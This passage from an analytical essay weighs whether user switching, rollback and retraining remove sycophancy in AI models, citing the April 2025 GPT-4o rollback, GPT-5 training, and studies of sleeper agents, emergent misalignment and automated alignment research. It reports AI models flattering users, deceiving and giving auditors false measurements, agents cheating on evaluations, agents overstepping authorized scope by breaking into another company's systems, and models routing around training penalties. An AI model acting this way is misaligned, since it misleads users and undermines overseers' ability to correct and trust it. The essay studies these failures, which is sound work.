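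An effect of that size could reverse the result of a buyer's trial. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time, and the buyer approves all its right answers and the 41% of its wrong answers that she mistakes for right ones. She approves about 82% of its answers. Model B is right only 60% of the time, but she mistakes 65% of its wrong answers for right ones, so she approves 86%. If she buys the model with the higher approval rate, she will choose B, which makes a third more errors than A.

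Later work has weakened this finding. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software had cut the stories so short that in about 87% of cases the model lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received none of the story. Under those conditions, a model can raise its score only by sounding convincing. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%.

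The reward model in that corrected test had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. This is encouraging for the defender, because voters evidently value accuracy enough for their preferences to train a model towards it, at least when the scorer can see the facts. But Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the original experiments, did not repeat the part with human reviewers, and still think the general danger plausible. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that ratings and misleading language rose together after approval training. More than 80% of a model's answers got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common on a test called Marketplace.

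### Results that buyers can check

Most of these experiments involved people chatting about quarrels, opinions or puzzles. A defender of the objection can reply that businesses buy models for results, which they can check. They can see whether code runs and whether customers' complaints stay resolved, and auditors can review a sample of decisions. The person who signs the contract is often not the person the model flatters, so fondness for the old model won't stop her from switching. She doesn't have to discover the flaw herself either, because researchers publish tests of sycophancy that her staff can run on any model they are considering.

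This reply is strong when the result doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but some business measures do depend on it. If a firm counts a complaint as resolved when the customer clicks a button to say she is happy, a model can score well by promising a refund that the firm will never pay. The firm would learn more by counting the customers who complain again within a month.

Critics and competitors also have reason to look for faults. *The Leaderboard Illusion* came partly from researchers at Cohere, whose own models competed on the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer votes than its rivals. But that fault was hurting Cohere. A company gains much less by exposing a fault that customers enjoy. If it advertised that a rival's model always takes the user's side, the rival might gain customers.

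Even so, a blunter model doesn't have to please everyone to stay on sale. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, 45% of people chose the neutral or the challenging model, which would be a large share of any market. Those people can protect themselves by switching, but the majority, who liked the agreeing model best, would not switch even though they could.

### Failures that show quickly, late or never

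How well switching models works as a remedy depends heavily on when the failure shows. Suppose a software firm's model writes 500 changes to its program a week, and each goes through automatic tests within minutes. With the old model, 3% of changes failed. The firm tries a new one and 8% fail, so by Friday it has 40 failures instead of the usual 15. That difference is too large to be luck, and the firm goes back to the old model by editing one line. The count doesn't depend on which model people prefer. But the tests catch only what somebody thought to test. Wen and colleagues' reviewers, students experienced in programming, wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Tests like those would miss a fault that appears only with unusually large orders.

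Other failures show only after many years. A 30-year-old who wants a bigger flat asks a model whether she can stop paying $200 a month into her pension for five years, and it warmly agrees. If her savings would have grown by 4% a year, she will have about $42,000 less at 65. By then the model will be long gone, so her experience won't help anyone choose among that year's models. But a pensions expert could have spotted the bad advice the day she got it. A bank that offered the model to its customers could pay someone to check a sample of its answers every week, which would reveal much of the failure within days rather than decades. A person using a chatbot at home has nobody checking its answers for her.

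Some failures never become visible to the people they harm. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel, read a model's verdict and wrote to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters when the verdict had criticized their behaviour, and in 50% when it had supported them. If the same held for 1,000 real users who had each treated a friend badly, 250 fewer would apologize or admit fault after a supportive verdict. If doing so would have saved the friendship for 100 of them, those 100 would lose a friend because of the model. None of them could tell that the model was the cause, because some friendships end whatever anybody says. They may well remember the model as supportive, and the provider's records would show satisfied customers who kept coming back.

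Researchers can detect this loss by randomly assigning people to different models and comparing the groups, but a single user cannot. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct the problem, and suggest that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model is released. If regulators also set a limit on sycophancy, the most flattering models could not be sold, so users would not have to notice the flaw or prefer a blunter model.

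## Whether retraining or rollback removes the flaw

A provider can repair a model for all its users at once, including those who enjoy the flaw and those who have never noticed it. This is the objection's best answer to the problem that customers may not want to leave a flattering model. But the provider first has to identify the flaw, and retraining also requires a way to tell which answers are better.

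### Four repairs, from hours to months

The quickest repair is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation. If the provider adds a line against flattery, the next conversation will include it. But the weights stay the same, so the model keeps whatever tendency it learned in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes system prompts as easy to change but weaker in effect than further training.

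Rollback took OpenAI about a day. It works only if the provider has an earlier version that lacks the flaw, and users lose every improvement since that version.

Retraining takes longer, mostly because someone has to find out which training works. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic study in which AI agents searched for ways to retrain small models. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each cost about $4 an hour to run, so a search cost at most about $960, not counting the processors. Commercial models are far larger, and a company would also have to test the retrained model before releasing it.

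Training a new model from scratch takes longest. OpenAI released GPT-5 100 days after it finished rolling back GPT-4o, but it had presumably started work on GPT-5 well before the rollback. A company that started only after discovering a flaw would need more time. Companies seldom publish what it costs to train a new model. The new model may also learn from the same text and similar ratings as the old one, so it could have the same flaw.

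### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o began with an effort to make ChatGPT more useful and popular. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that by April 2025 OpenAI had come to treat the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the most promising ones on some users. Those users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

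The reward for thumbs-up clicks was one of several changes in the update. According to OpenAI, others involved the chatbot's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model flatter users. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The update went through several checks before its release.

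| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Good results, but the tests looked mainly for harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off |

Only the hands-on testing picked up the problem, and unlike the other checks, it produced an impression rather than numbers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

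The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It started the rollback on Monday and finished it on Tuesday. The bad version was in use for about five days, the last two with the changed system prompt. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short episode reached many people.

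OpenAI responded quickly largely because the flattery was so obvious. Users complained immediately, and one showed that the chatbot had said a café serving soggy cereal had potential. A subtler change might have stayed in place for months, because the update had done well on all the company's measurements.

The rollback also left part of the flaw in place. OpenAI went back to a late-March version that staff called GG. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

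Suppose GG flattered users in 10% of its answers and HH in 15%. Rolling back from HH to GG would then have removed a third of the flattery, but anyone who compared GG only with HH might have thought the problem solved. Going back to a version that flattered in 5% of answers would have removed two-thirds, but that version would have been worse at code and mathematics. The provider, too, therefore loses something by switching models, and it loses more with each useful improvement it has made since the flaw appeared.

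ChatGPT went on flattering some people through the summer, until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The count doesn't separate crises before the rollback from later ones, and we can't tell from it how many a less flattering model would have prevented. But it is a reason to doubt that the problem ended on April 29.

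### Training a known flaw away

OpenAI made a more thorough repair with GPT-5. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations resembling those of real users, and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early trials with real users, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

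If the harm falls in proportion to the flattery, the change removed a share *q* of about 0.7 of the harm. That is a large improvement, but roughly three in ten of the flattering answers would remain. OpenAI measured the reduction with its own scoring, so the scorers may have overlooked the same things in the test that they overlooked in training.

Some outside evidence supports this. Kirgis and colleagues' ratings of open praise were also lower for the later model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, who found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

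OpenAI used a similar method against deception. It gave its reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as a search with a broken search tool, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. On coding tasks of this kind, the older model, o3, answered deceptively 47% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When a question referred to a missing image, the rate fell from 87% to 9%. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, also found less deception in GPT-5 than in o3 in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. But GPT-5 still sometimes broke explicit promises or gave auditors false measurements.

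Some flaws take little training to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied a problem in which a model trained on bad examples of one narrow task starts to give malicious answers about unrelated things. The OpenAI researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had learned this from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using fewer than 150 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned. Training it instead on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left 0.5% misaligned.

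This supports the defender, but the researchers had created the flaw themselves, with brief training that they could counteract directly. They warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light retraining can fix every bad behaviour. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a tendency to agree with people may come from most of what a model has read, which may make it much harder to reverse.

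Chen and colleagues covered a wider range of problems. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten flaws, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. For each flaw, the agents proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model with it, checked its scores on three to five tests and tried again. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten flaws, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

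The agents improved on all ten but may not have eliminated any of them. For sycophancy, the study reports two runs of the full system, in which the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. When the agents optimized against a single test, the improvement did not generalize, so a company that retrains until one sycophancy score looks good may have improved little besides that score.

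The researchers also tried a larger model, having Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours retraining an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The best retrained version used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten flaws, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. Large companies with a good test can apparently make much of such a repair in days.

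### What a repair can leave behind

A retrained model may behave well on the test and badly elsewhere. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave badly only under a particular condition. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove this behaviour, and the models looked safe whenever the condition was absent. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that a repair can miss a flaw, but not how often this happens with flaws that arise by accident.

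More recently, Wang and colleagues looked inside models for what the tests miss. They identified a pattern of internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona", a character who says malicious things. The pattern was stronger in every misaligned model they examined. It also rose noticeably when only 5% of a model's training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their main test for misalignment. The pattern also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test too, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive.

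Given these findings, a score of zero is weak evidence that a flaw has gone, but a provider that monitors the model's internal activity might notice a flaw before users complain. However, the researchers knew which misbehaviour to look for, and they compared the model before and after a short period of training. Finding an unknown flaw after months of training would be harder.

Retraining may suppress a tendency without deleting it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied internal patterns in four open-weight models. Turning individual patterns down brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of bad answers, while turning them up made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of cases. The researchers searched a large collection of web text for the patterns' origins and found many stories about villains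 and domination. If models learn these characters from ordinary text, a repaired model probably still contains them, and later training could bring them out again.

There is little direct evidence on how long repairs last. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses methods for preventing a bad trait from developing during training. One method penalized internal activity linked to misalignment, but the model got around the penalty on a second pass through the training data. Another penalized one internal representation of a trait, but the model came to represent the trait differently. The paper's own method, which blocks the representation completely, still worked after a second pass. But two passes through a small set of examples are a mild test compared with the training a commercial model gets between releases.

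Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters because providers keep training their models to write better code and finish longer jobs. If each round of training undoes part of the repair, the provider has to test for the old flaw after every round.

A repair can also do harm. Because fixing one problem can aggravate another, Chen and colleagues had Sonnet 5 work on all ten flaws in Opus 4.8 together, and they rejected any method that made any of them significantly worse. Wang and colleagues studied an internal version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and sometimes gave vulnerable users dangerous advice. Training it on benign text written by people made it give such advice more often.

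### Who marks the flaw

Retraining moves a model towards whatever the training signal rewards. If that signal is again the approval of ordinary users, the model learns to avoid flattery they recognize and dislike, but keeps flattery they mistake for good advice.

Suppose a model gives 100 flattering answers a day, and the people or programs that grade it recognize 70 of them. Retraining removes 63 of those 70 but none of the other 30. The graders report a 90% fall in flattery, but the real fall is 63%. If 20 of the 63 were replaced by subtler flattery that the graders miss, the real fall is only 43%, and the graders still report 90%.

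It therefore matters whether a repair relied on something other than users' approval. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT, which it developed with more than 170 mental health experts, clearly did. The updated model's answers to people in distress fell short of the desired behaviour 65% to 80% less often than those of the August version.

| Repair | What marked the flaw or the better answer | Did it depend on users' approval? |
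|---|---|---|
| Prompt change and rollback, April 2025 | Users' complaints and early usage data, which staff interpreted | Partly |
| New feedback rules that OpenAI announced after the rollback | Users' satisfaction over a longer period | Yes |
| GPT-5's training against sycophancy | A score for how sycophantic each answer was | Not directly |
| ChatGPT's update on distress, October 2025 | Standards shaped by mental health experts | No |
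| Wang and colleagues' retraining | Examples of correct code or health advice | No |
| Chen and colleagues' retraining | Several tests chosen in advance | No |

The measured successes in the table all used a signal other than users' approval. This supports the objection, because a company can keep collecting thumbs-up clicks and still train against a particular flaw that the clicks reward. Once someone has defined the flaw and built a test for it, the retraining itself can be cheap.

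The critic can reply that defining the flaw is the hard part. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests already measured, and their sycophancy tests check whether a model departs from the truth to agree with a user. Many questions people ask chatbots have no agreed answer to check against. A language model graded some of the tests, and its standard for a good answer may come partly from human ratings.

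Experts can help a company mark more kinds of flaws. A psychiatrist can recognize a dangerous reply to someone in crisis even if the user found it comforting. But experts too can judge only what they see, and someone who reads single answers will miss advice that becomes harmful when a model repeats it every evening for a month. The Stanford team made a similar complaint about long conversations.

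The difficulty grows when AI systems also do the repair work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research includes tasks where people can't reliably tell good work from bad. Automated researchers could therefore produce a convincing safety case that contains a serious mistake, even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. A faulty safety case is worse than finding no repair, because the company releases the model believing that the problem is fixed.

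Chen and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem by choosing flaws with fixed tests, but they still caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result.

A company may undo even a good repair to meet its other goals. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI may have met that goal without bringing back any flattery. But the return rates that had favoured HH were again an official target, and a sycophancy test protects users only if the company is willing to act on the result when doing so would lose some of them.

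### Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from release

A provider can avoid much of this trouble by finding the flaw before release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety.

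The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had seemed to stay within its authorized scope. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be right because the tests presented different situations. A perfect score on one test therefore guarantees little about other situations, and the next version fell short on scope in OpenAI's own testing.

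Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1's persistence. The model was less inclined to give up when a task got hard, which customers want from a model that works alone, but this may also have led it to carry on when it should have stopped to ask.

Because the model had not gone on sale, customers kept using GPT-6 Astra. No business had rewritten its prompts for the new model, and no user had grown fond of it. If 1,000 firms had adopted it before OpenAI found the fault, and each had needed $10,000 of work to return to the previous model, they would have spent $10 million in total. Some would have asked to keep the new model because it finished more of their work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after the announcement (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). We can't infer from its higher score on professional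 tasks whether it stays within its instructions.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials went well. Shelving GPT-6.1 is consistent with that promise, but deception and unauthorized actions would anger customers who discovered them. A model whose only fault was agreeing with people too warmly would test the promise harder, because trial users would probably want it released.
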